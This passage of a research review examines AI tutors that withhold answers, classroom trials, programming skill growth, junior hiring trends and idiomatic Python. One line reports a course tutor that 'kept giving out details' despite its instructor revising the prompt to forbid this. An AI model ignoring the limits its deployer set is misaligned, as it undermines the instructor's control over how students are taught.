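The model that writes a student's program can instead ask questions about it and give hints if it is told to withhold the answer. Results from classrooms vary widely. Instructors at 19 universities raised exam scores by about 0.3 standard deviations with AI tools they had designed for their own courses. At the University of Maryland, students whose courses came with an AI tutor got lower grades, although few of them opened it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and other subjects besides programming. The studies of programming are small, and in one, the students whose assistant was told to act as a teacher and withhold solutions had the lowest average score.

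### How a tutoring assistant works

A tutoring assistant usually differs from an ordinary one mainly in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the student types anything. A typical tutor first asks for the student's attempt, or at least a guess at the cause of the problem. It then gives increasingly specific hints, but not the full solution. Once the program works, it checks that the student understands the correction, for example by setting a similar problem.

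Suppose a beginning student writes a Python loop to add up a list of three ferry fares. The first line is `for i in range(len(fares) + 1):` and the second is `total = total + fares[i]`. Python numbers the positions in the list 0, 1 and 2, but the loop also tries position 3, so the program stops with an error. The student pastes the code into the assistant and types "fix this".

An ordinary assistant deletes the `+ 1` and returns the corrected loop, perhaps with a note that the original ran one step too far. The student pastes in the new loop and gets the right total.

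A tutor asks the student to write down the value of `i` on each pass through the loop. If the student writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and sees nothing wrong, the tutor asks which positions a list of three fares has. If that doesn't help, it suggests comparing the last value of `i` with the last position, and leaves the student to change the line. Afterwards it asks for a loop that compares each fare with the next. A student who has only learned to delete `+ 1` will probably write `range(len(fares))` and get the same error, because the last fare has no fare after it. The loop has to stop one step earlier, with `range(len(fares) - 1)`.

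*Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) describes VibeLearner, a tutor that runs inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. VibeLearner sends the model the student's request along with a prompt that sets out the assistant's role, the learner's task, the requirements for a reply and the rules of the current mode. In Socratic mode, the assistant asks guiding questions and withholds direct solutions. In Hinted mode, it also gives some practical guidance, and in Show-and-Tell mode, it explains a concept step by step with small examples. The chosen mode applies to the whole conversation. VibeLearner can read only the open file and any code the student selects.

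Sapoglu and Mohamed tested VibeLearner, Copilot and an unrestricted assistant that used the same model as VibeLearner on five common misconceptions, including the one about the end of a loop. When a simulated beginner demanded a fix for a crashing loop, Copilot and the unrestricted assistant supplied one, while VibeLearner asked the beginner to trace the values of `i`. When a simulated intermediate learner asked why the loop failed, VibeLearner and the unrestricted assistant both explained it correctly. The unrestricted assistant mainly used its explanation to justify a corrected line, whereas VibeLearner explained the general rule for numbering positions.

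No students took part, and only one expert judged the replies. The comparison therefore shows that a prompt can change how an assistant responds, but it provides no evidence about learning. Sapoglu and Mohamed also warn that a tutor may feel slow to students who are used to instant code.

The right amount of help depends on the learner. The Learning Agency held focus groups on CS50.ai, a tutor from Harvard's introductory computer science course, and Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Confident programmers liked CS50.ai because it identified the fault immediately, but beginners found it overwhelming or too technical. Khanmigo's gradual approach helped beginners, but experienced students sometimes found it too broad or inefficient.

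General assistants have learning modes too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT and Google added guided learning to Gemini. Both lead students through a problem with questions and hints. Anthropic gave its agent Claude Code a learning style that leaves short pieces of the program for the user to write and marks each gap with a comment. Students can leave any of these modes when they want a finished answer, so the modes do little for someone determined to have the assistant do the work.

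### Small studies of programming students

In the University of New South Wales experiment, one group of students used ChatGPT without tutoring instructions, so their results show what a tutor would have to improve on. They wrote better code than the group without AI but remembered less about it. Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in how much the two groups forgot over the next 48 hours, so the gap must have arisen during the exercises.

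Both groups spent about four minutes on the easiest exercise. On the hardest, students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and students with ChatGPT for 5.9. The students without AI also reported a steeper rise in mental effort as the exercises became harder. If the ChatGPT group remembered less because they did less of the work themselves, a tutor has to get students to do that work on the hardest problems, where they are most tempted to take a finished answer.

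*The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education* (Jošt et al., 2024) reports a ten-week study of 32 second-year students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia who were learning React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. For nine weeks they could use any AI assistant on their four assignments, and two experienced teaching assistants also helped them. In the tenth week they had two hours to build an application without AI, while the teaching assistants watched, but they could still use Google and the React documentation.

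Students who reported using AI more to generate code or find bugs had lower final grades. The link was weaker for students who used it to get explanations. This fits the results for working developers in the Trio trial who asked for explanations, and it has the same limitation, because students chose how to use the assistant. They also described their AI use from memory after receiving their grades. Jošt and colleagues waited until then so that nobody would fear losing marks for an honest answer, but a poor grade may have led some students to remember relying on AI more than they did.

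*AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper by a team at Tsinghua University, reports a trial that did randomize the type of assistant. Its 54 students, mostly first-year undergraduates, were learning algorithms for contest-style programming problems. All three groups used the same model. One group had an ordinary assistant, and another had an assistant instructed to act as a teacher and withhold complete solutions. The third used the team's own system, also called AI Cosmos, which withheld solutions too but let students write, run and debug code alongside the conversation.

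All students had two training sessions. In each, they studied one problem with their assistant, tried a second with help only when they needed it, and solved a third on their own. To move on, they had to write programs that passed every test on all three. A week later they attempted two new problems.

| Result a week later | Ordinary assistant | Teacher prompt | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 18 | 19 |
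| Average score out of 100 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Average number of problems mastered, out of 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Two experts, who didn't know which assistant each student had used, counted a problem as mastered if the student's program contained a substantially complete and correct version of the intended algorithm. By this measure, AI Cosmos did significantly better than the teacher prompt, but its lead over the ordinary assistant may be due to chance.

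The group with the teacher prompt had the lowest average score, 11.7 points below the group with the ordinary assistant. With so few students, that difference is very uncertain. The 95% interval, calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper, runs from about 32 points lower to 9 points higher. Dropouts are also a concern, because although some of the 140 students recruited didn't continue because they already knew the material, others left before the end.

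The ordinary assistant may have done so well because the training routine required its users to solve the third problem in each session themselves, so they could not delegate everything. The team also suggests that hints about an algorithm help less when students can't immediately try them out in code. That is plausible, but the team was testing its own product, and the trial varied several features of the system at once.

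The same paper describes a trial with 111 students preparing for a law exam. Students whose assistant was prompted to act as a teacher improved by 2.8 points more than those with an ordinary assistant, but chance could easily explain the difference. So neither trial provides good evidence that such a prompt is enough to improve learning.

### Mathematics with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial of withholding answers, conducted with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

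Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had one of two assistants based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers told both assistants to act as tutors. One, called GPT Base, had no further safeguards. They also gave the other, GPT Tutor, the correct solutions, the mistakes teachers expected students to make, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

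| Average score | Books and notes only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The figures for the two assistants are the average without AI plus the estimated effect. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 percentage points lower than those who had practised without AI, a drop of 17%. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as those without AI, even though their practice scores had been more than twice as high.

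Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base had taught students wrong methods, since it gave a correct answer only about half the time. If so, students should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it most often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the more common kind. They think the main cause was that students used GPT Base as a "crutch"; the most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

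GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't completely separate the effects of the two. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, so an ordinary assistant would now raise practice scores more, but students could also rely on it more to do the work for them.

Students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without the tutor.

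### Courses where few students opened the tutor

The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all of its 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses or teach without it (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026). The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Subjects ranged from English and mathematics to biology and social science (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026).

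Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when the researchers compared sections of the same course. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with access also participated much less in discussions, quizzes and other activities on the course website. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

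Yet only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant at all, and about 40% of those had only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these figures from the full paper make the main result hard to believe. If the whole effect came from users, their grades would have had to fall by about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

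Something other than use of the assistant must therefore explain most of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions, but this can't explain lower grades among students who never used the assistant. Differences between instructors may have contributed, since there were only 15 in each group and instructors largely determine how demanding a course is.

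The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had it set to tutor mode at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is good reason for universities not to expect better grades just from adding an assistant to the course website, but it is weak evidence that tutoring does harm.

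Low use can also limit the effect of an assistant set up as a tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students practised mathematics on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach them rather than give answers. Students seldom used Khanmigo, and their scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor.

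Barshay describes a mathematics tutor called Goblins that attracted more students. It could speak to them through a cartoon version of their teacher, and teachers chose which problems to assign. Of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona, half solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. But students were not randomly assigned to use it, so the more frequent users may have scored higher just because they were more motivated.

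### Tools designed by the instructor

The best results from a large trial come from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes on applied subjects such as statistics, machine learning, forecasting and data analysis. Some of this work is close to programming, but the researchers don't report a separate result for programming courses.

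Each instructor proposed AI tools for their own class, but allowing ChatGPT for homework did not qualify. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait a term. The tools included coaching agents that asked Socratic questions, tutors for exam practice, and role-play with simulated clients or colleagues. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

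The researchers compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor. Average exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to classes still waiting for the tools, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of students with the tools would score above the average of those without them. An analysis of class averages gave a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Students' engagement and course evaluations did not change measurably.

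These instructors had volunteered, and instructors who are less interested in AI may not achieve as much. They also received technical help, regular online meetings and two workshops, but the waiting group had the same support, so that alone doesn't explain the gain. Li and colleagues can't say which tools worked, because there were too few classes to compare them. The average class used AI for three different teaching purposes.

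In a smaller study at Harvard, lecturers wrote instructions for an AI tutor for each lesson of their physics course. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the 194 students may have learned up to twice as much with the tutor as in a class where they worked in groups with an instructor.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The table covers the large randomized trials. It leaves out the programming studies because none of them compared learners who used a tutor that withholds answers with learners who used no AI.

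| Trial | Subject | Did the assistant withhold answers? | Teacher's part | Final measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | No | Reviewed the topic first | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics | Yes | Also supplied solutions and common mistakes | Exam without AI | No difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Many university subjects | Rarely | Chose the course materials | Final grade | 0.37 SD lower |
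| Oreopoulos and Low | School mathematics | Yes | Used it in existing remedial sessions | Mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher |
| Li and colleagues | Statistics, data analysis and related subjects | Mostly, until students had tried | Designed the tools | Supervised exam | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |

Withholding answers seems to prevent harm more reliably than it produces a gain. It removed the loss in the Turkish school but did not raise exam scores, and Khanmigo's gains were small. Withholding answers is also hard to enforce. One instructor in the 19-university trial revised a prompt several times, but the assistant "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Even if the tutor never reveals an answer, students can open an ordinary assistant in another window. In the Turkish school, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that they didn't.

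Students also have to be willing to use a tutor, and one that doesn't give answers is less convenient than the alternatives, such as the agent that students preferred in the game experiment. Teachers can help by building the tutor into assigned work. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found in two trials of a reading program for elementary-school children that support from a person in the room improved engagement with an AI tutor.

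Teachers' involvement is probably the best explanation for the gains at the 19 universities, because instructors knew where their students usually got stuck and could revise the tools during the term. Giving teachers some control is not enough. The Maryland instructors could select materials and change the assistant's mode, but few changed the mode. A person doesn't always have to lead the tutoring, though. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Both kinds of tutor began with a list of the student's mistakes on an earlier test, which showed what to work on.

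The choice of final test can change a study's conclusion. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice problems, they would have reported that both assistants were highly effective. Li and colleagues excluded ten classes' results from their analysis of learning because students could have used AI in the exam. This exclusion was unplanned but necessary to measure what students could do on their own. The Maryland trial used final grades, which can include homework as well as exams, so they are a less direct measure of unaided ability. The *AI Cosmos* paper describes its last test as contest-style but doesn't state that students took it without AI. Homework grades alone are also a poor measure of unaided ability in a programming course, since a student who delegated every assignment to AI could get full marks.

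## How programming skill builds up when assistants do the practice work

It takes years to become a good programmer, but most trials of AI assistants last between an hour and a term. In the longest record so far, from competitive programming, people whose practice looked AI-assisted improved slightly less than others, except among those who had reached contests that forbid AI. At work, agents now do many of the small tasks that used to train beginners. Fewer young people are finding jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The evidence that experienced programmers are losing skills still comes mostly from their own impressions.

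### Eight years of contest practice

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website of programming puzzles, from 2018 to 2025. Users submit programs, the site runs them against tests, and users can correct and resubmit any that fail. They also enter timed contests, which give them a rating like a chess player's. Nobody supervises the practice or the contests. The site has banned AI in contests since September 2024 but can't enforce the ban.

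Yao identified 2,480 of these users as finalists in the ICPC, a contest for university teams of three, or the IOI, a contest for individuals. Both competitions do keep AI out. According to *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in competitive programming, the organizers search contestants at the door and have them work on a local network with no internet access.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relies on three patterns that AI use would probably leave in practice records: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and resubmitting less often within 30 minutes of a failure. People who write a program by hand usually fail a few times and fix the bugs, while those who paste in an assistant's solution often pass at once. If the pasted solution fails, they may not be able to fix code they didn't write.

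These habits alone can't separate people who delegate their practice to AI from people who use it as a tutor. Both may pass on the first attempt, but only the second group has practised. Yao expresses this as

*z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), with *L*(0, *a*) = 0,

where *z* is the skill a person has without AI, *e* is their effort in practice and *a* is their use of AI. Yao assumes that AI makes effort more productive but builds no skill without it. The practice records give a rough idea of *a*, and a supervised contest measures *z*.

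If this is right, the habits should be linked to slower improvement among ordinary Codeforces users, some of whom let AI do their practice and some of whom don't. There should be no such link among finalists, because most people who let AI do their practice would have failed to qualify.

The results fit this prediction, but the differences are small. Among 5,283 active users who were not finalists, those whose habits were one standard deviation stronger gained 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, compared with an average gain of 300 across all active users. Among 1,407 finalists, the shortfall was about 4 points, with a 95% interval from 16 fewer points to 9 more. Among non-finalists, the shortfall was larger for people who had started more recently. For the same difference in habits, it was about 6 points for those who entered their first rated contest between 2015 and 2018, and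 34 points for those who started after GitHub first let programmers try Copilot in June 2021.

Among 67 ICPC finalists who had started since June 2021, by contrast, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like habits were on teams that solved slightly more problems in the finals. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.055). There was no such relationship among contestants who had started before 2019.

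These are associations, because users chose how to practise and Yao never observed them using AI. The habits may partly reflect something other than AI use. They were more common among people who started after June 2021 than among those who started before 2019, but people who started shortly before Copilot practised similarly at the same stage. The gap was also widest on fairly hard problems, rather than the easy ones an assistant was most likely to get right. Finalists often have coaches and teammates, who could protect their progress however they practise.

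Another weakness is that, to measure people's habits, Yao had to leave out those who rarely practised after 2022, which removed 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others. When Yao used the loosest rule for inclusion, finalists with stronger AI-like habits also gained fewer rating points, which the theory doesn't predict. Yao calls the difference between the two groups suggestive.

If supervised contests do separate the two kinds of user, they might select people who would have practised properly anyway, or they might lead people to practise properly because they expect to be tested without AI. Yao's data fit both explanations. The second would matter more to teachers, since an exam without AI would then improve how students practise as well as measure the result.

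### When lost practice outweighs the help

An assistant that raises output today can lower it later if it slows the growth of the user's skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programmer's output grows by 10% a year as their skill improves. An assistant adds 20% to their output immediately but slows that yearly growth to 4%. If output without the assistant starts at 100, then after *t* years it is 100 × 1.10^*t* without the assistant and 120 × 1.04^*t* with it.

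| Years | Yearly output without the assistant | Yearly output with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 125 |
| 3 | 133 | 135 |
| 4 | 146 | 140 |
| 5 | 161 | 146 |
| 10 | 259 | 178 |

The two are equal when

*t* = ln 1.2 / ln(1.10 / 1.04) ≈ 3.3 years.

The programmer with the assistant stays ahead in total work done until about the sixth year, because it takes that long for later losses to offset the early gains. An employer who expects a programmer to leave within three years therefore has little reason to worry about the lost skill, but the programmer still has reason to worry about it.

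A better assistant can prevent the crossover. If the factor of 1.2 grows by about 6% a year (1.10 / 1.04 = 1.058), the programmer with the assistant stays 20% ahead. By the fifth year, the assistant would have to add 59% to output, which is quite possible given how quickly agents have improved. But if the programmer who practised without the assistant also started using the improved version in the fifth year, they would produce 32% more than the other programmer, because they would have the same tool and more skill.

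The result depends above all on the assumption that output is still proportional to the user's own skill. If an agent fixes the 29 February bug equally well for anyone who asks, losing some skill doesn't reduce a user's output on that task. The assumption is more realistic for work such as designing a refund system, where the user has to know what to ask for and recognize a bad answer.

The drop from 10% to 4% is also a guess, because no study has measured yearly growth in programming skill with and without an assistant. In the Trio trial, developers with AI scored about a quarter lower on the quiz. If yearly growth also fell by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%, the crossover would come after about eight years instead of three. If the assistant helped people learn faster, there would be no crossover.

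People's skills could easily develop differently. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a mathematical study of skill and effort, finds that AI can raise output at every level of skill and still lower average output in the long run, because it changes how many people reach each level. Under some conditions, the population splits into more and less skilled groups. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that shows some sign of this. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their results were more often either good or poor.

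### What juniors learn from small tasks

Junior programmers have traditionally learned much of the job from minor tasks. A junior assigned the date-of-birth fault in the travel app has to find the function that checks dates, and so learns how the app is organized. They may try a fix that breaks something else. A reviewer then points out that a second form has the same fault, and next time the junior checks for repeated faults unprompted. If a senior colleague assigns the issue to an agent instead and merges the result, the fault is fixed without anyone getting that practice.

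*Agents That Teach* (2026) uses the term incidental learning for skills people acquire while trying to do something else. Before agents, a programmer with a problem would search for answers, read explanations, weigh the alternatives and write a fix they could justify. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) attributes most of his own judgment to thousands of such small repetitions, including debugging, reviewing other people's code and living with designs that turned out badly. He advises newcomers to predict what might fail before they prompt an agent, and to solve some problems by hand.

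Yao cites research on a precedent, robotic surgery. The robot let the expert at the console do more of the operation alone, so trainees took part less. The approved way of training stopped working well, though some trainees found other ways to practise.

The direct evidence in programming comes from interviews. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) draws on interviews with eight juniors about to enter the profession and six engineers with at least six years' experience. It concludes that AI is taking over the entry-level tasks through which people become senior engineers. This is a plausible account of how the harm would occur, but 14 interviews can't establish how often it does.

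Code review is the other main source of on-the-job learning. Yao cites research that found open-source developers learn most from their peers. At the company that doubled its merged pull requests, human reviewers began commenting on a smaller share of changes. Programmers could also learn from an AI reviewer's comments if they read them rather than just passing them to an agent to fix.

Any shortage of experienced people would take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a junior whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035. By then, the employer that saved on training may not be the one that needs the senior engineer.

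### Fewer first jobs

Juniors can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. The most influential evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

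Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

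The 19% covers all the most exposed occupations, from customer service to programming. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for software developers alone: employment of those aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. The Index also used payroll data for millions of workers, probably the same records that produced the 19%, so its figure is unlikely to be independent confirmation.

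Two economists at Google, which sells AI tools, dispute the explanation. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply at that time, and many exposed jobs are in industries sensitive to borrowing costs. Nearly half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI.

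They also argue that the narrow age group makes any general slowdown in hiring look larger than it is. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, although nobody has lost a job. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers move into them. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with this explanation.

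Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections well. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate. They also found that companies cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than ageing alone would explain. Leaving out computer occupations made little difference, so a slump in technology hiring can't account for the whole pattern.

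Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to about 9 points. This correction may be too strict, because AI may affect graduates' jobs by doing what people learn in formal education. The payroll sample may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the same comparison gave a gap of about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in a national survey, and the survey estimate was compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

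Other data also support a break around the end of 2022 but don't establish its cause. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that when ChatGPT appeared, hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly compared with that of older workers in the same industries. Such a sudden drop is hard to attribute to work AI had already taken over, though employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do some of the work. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study of programming-intensive occupations, Crane and Soto (2026) find that employment at all ages is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. A slowdown in the industries that employ these workers doesn't explain the change.

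Studies of particular employers have also had mixed results. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted agents, though they couldn't rule out a substantial fall among engineers. Another study, summarized in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Stan reports in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (2026) that start-ups built around AI hire 15% fewer entry-level staff than comparable start-ups without it, but the founders of the AI start-ups may have wanted small, experienced teams anyway.

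Overall demand for programmers seems to be recovering. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US listings for software jobs are up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. On this evidence, beginners probably have a harder time finding programming jobs than they did in 2022, and AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody can yet say how large a part. Stokel-Walker's *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (2026) connects the University of New South Wales experiment to the supply of engineers, but the experiment tested what students remembered, not whether anyone hired them.

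### Whether supervising agents requires years of writing code

One side of the debate holds that people can supervise agents well only if they have spent years writing code themselves. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that juniors can't skip coding and go straight to writing specifications, because a precise specification requires a deep understanding of code. Someone who can't debug will also miss subtle faults in an agent's work and be unable to take over when the agent fails. Osmani similarly argues that programmers three years into their careers may now receive plausible code faster than they learn to judge it.

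Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some indirect support. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. If AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable, employers will want more experienced people while offering fewer chances to gain experience. The researchers caution that this pattern doesn't establish cause.

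The opposing view is that the necessary skills are changing, as they did when compilers spared programmers from writing machine instructions. Engineers told Vella and Blincoe that their work had moved from writing code to checking it, which fits this view. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, one participant described a product manager who now uses an agent for operations that once required a developer. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that entry-level work may shift towards whatever people still do better than AI. A junior might, for instance, spend the first year testing agents' changes and talking to users.

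Programmers seem to favour continued practice. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a job board's survey of European IT professionals. In it, 82% thought learning to code was still worthwhile, though people who have already learned to code have an obvious reason to think so.

Earlier tools provide examples for both sides. Satellite navigation weakened people's ability to find their way, and most of them have accepted the loss because the device rarely fails. By contrast, a study that Yao cites found that chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. A player who trains against a computer still has to choose every move and play without it in tournaments.

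The comparison with navigation or compilers will become stronger as agents become more reliable. For now, someone has to recognize and repair their failures, and we don't know whether people can learn to do so mainly by inspecting agents' work. The professionals who explained an agent's changes well after hardly looking at the code had learned to program before agents existed, so their success doesn't show whether new programmers could learn this way.

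### Skills that experienced programmers already have

Yao's study concerns people failing to develop skill, rather than losing skill they once had. There is little evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgment, found only industry data on coding activity and programmers' own reports. In *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 software engineers about working with AI and describes engineers who feel uncertain about their skills and disconnected from their code. Their doubts could reflect a real decline in skill or a change in what the job demands. Similarly, the developers who stayed out of METR's second trial to avoid working without AI may still be able to code manually but have lost patience with it.

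The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a Polish study in which experienced doctors got an AI system that points out precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they got it, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

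The drop may not be a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. The doctors did not find significantly fewer growths per examination or fewer advanced ones, which would be surprising if their ability had really declined.

Lenharo also describes a clearer case over a longer period, a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Workers at a call centre fared better. When their AI assistant failed, they still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it, according to research that Yao cites. But they had continued to deal with customers themselves, with the assistant's help. A programmer who delegates whole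 tasks to agents is more like the accountants, and could go for months without debugging anything by hand.

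## Whether the main value lies in teaching idiomatic code

AI coding assistants can write code for programmers and show them how experienced users of a language would write it. The argument that this teaching is worth more than the writing is plausible for experienced programmers who are learning a new language and still write much of their code by hand. It has become hard to defend for programmers in general. In 2026, engineers used agents to rewrite two programs, each more than half a million lines long, in a new language, and one of those engineers deliberately put off making the code idiomatic.

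### An idiom in Python

Suppose the travel app has a list of ferry fares and needs a second list with only the fares below 20 euros. A programmer who has come to Python from the language C might write:

```python
cheap = []
for i in range(len(fares)):
    if fares[i] < 20:
        cheap.append(fares[i])
```

An experienced Python programmer would normally write:

```python
cheap = [fare for fare in fares if fare < 20]
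```

Both versions produce the same list. The second is a list comprehension, one of Python's best-known idioms. It uses no position numbers, so the programmer can't run past the end of the list by miscounting. Anyone who knows the idiom can see at once that it builds a new list, but they would have to read all four lines of the loop to tell. The gain in speed is tiny. In *From Copilot to Pilot*, Pudari and Ernst (2023) found that a list comprehension saved about one second on 100 million items compared with a longer version.

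Some idioms also prevent faults. When a programmer writes `with open("fares.csv") as file:`, Python closes the file at the end of the block even if an error occurs halfway through. Someone who opens and closes the file in separate steps can easily leave it open after an error. But idioms can be overused. A comprehension with two loops and three conditions is usually harder to read than the same code written as ordinary loops.

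Researchers have written programs that search large bodies of code for recurring patterns that serve a particular purpose. According to *Token Sugar* (2025), this "idiom mining" usually aims to help people reuse and read code, and to inform the design of programming languages.

### The argument for teaching

Nobody prominent seems to have made the whole argument, but it can be assembled from practitioners' accounts. It has four steps:

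1. Programmers who already know one language can pick up the basic syntax of another quickly. Not knowing its customs holds them back for longer, because their code works but looks foreign to colleagues.
2. Models have learned those customs from enormous amounts of existing code.
3. An assistant can correct a programmer's own code within seconds, and specific corrections to work one has just done are good feedback.
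4. Programmers keep what they learn and use it in all their later work, whereas someone has to check generated code every time.

Pudari and Ernst hoped that assistants would steer novices towards idioms, but noted that the tools could also do the opposite. The blog post *Practicing Elixir in the age of AI coding assistants* suggests that people might learn a programming language by watching an assistant solve exercises and then reading its solutions. Neither source claims that assistants are more valuable for teaching than for writing code.

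### What holds newcomers back

Newcomers have to learn more than customs. Syntax can hold them back too, as it did in a pilot for the Trio trial. But knowing syntax and customs doesn't help much if the programmer misunderstands what the code does.

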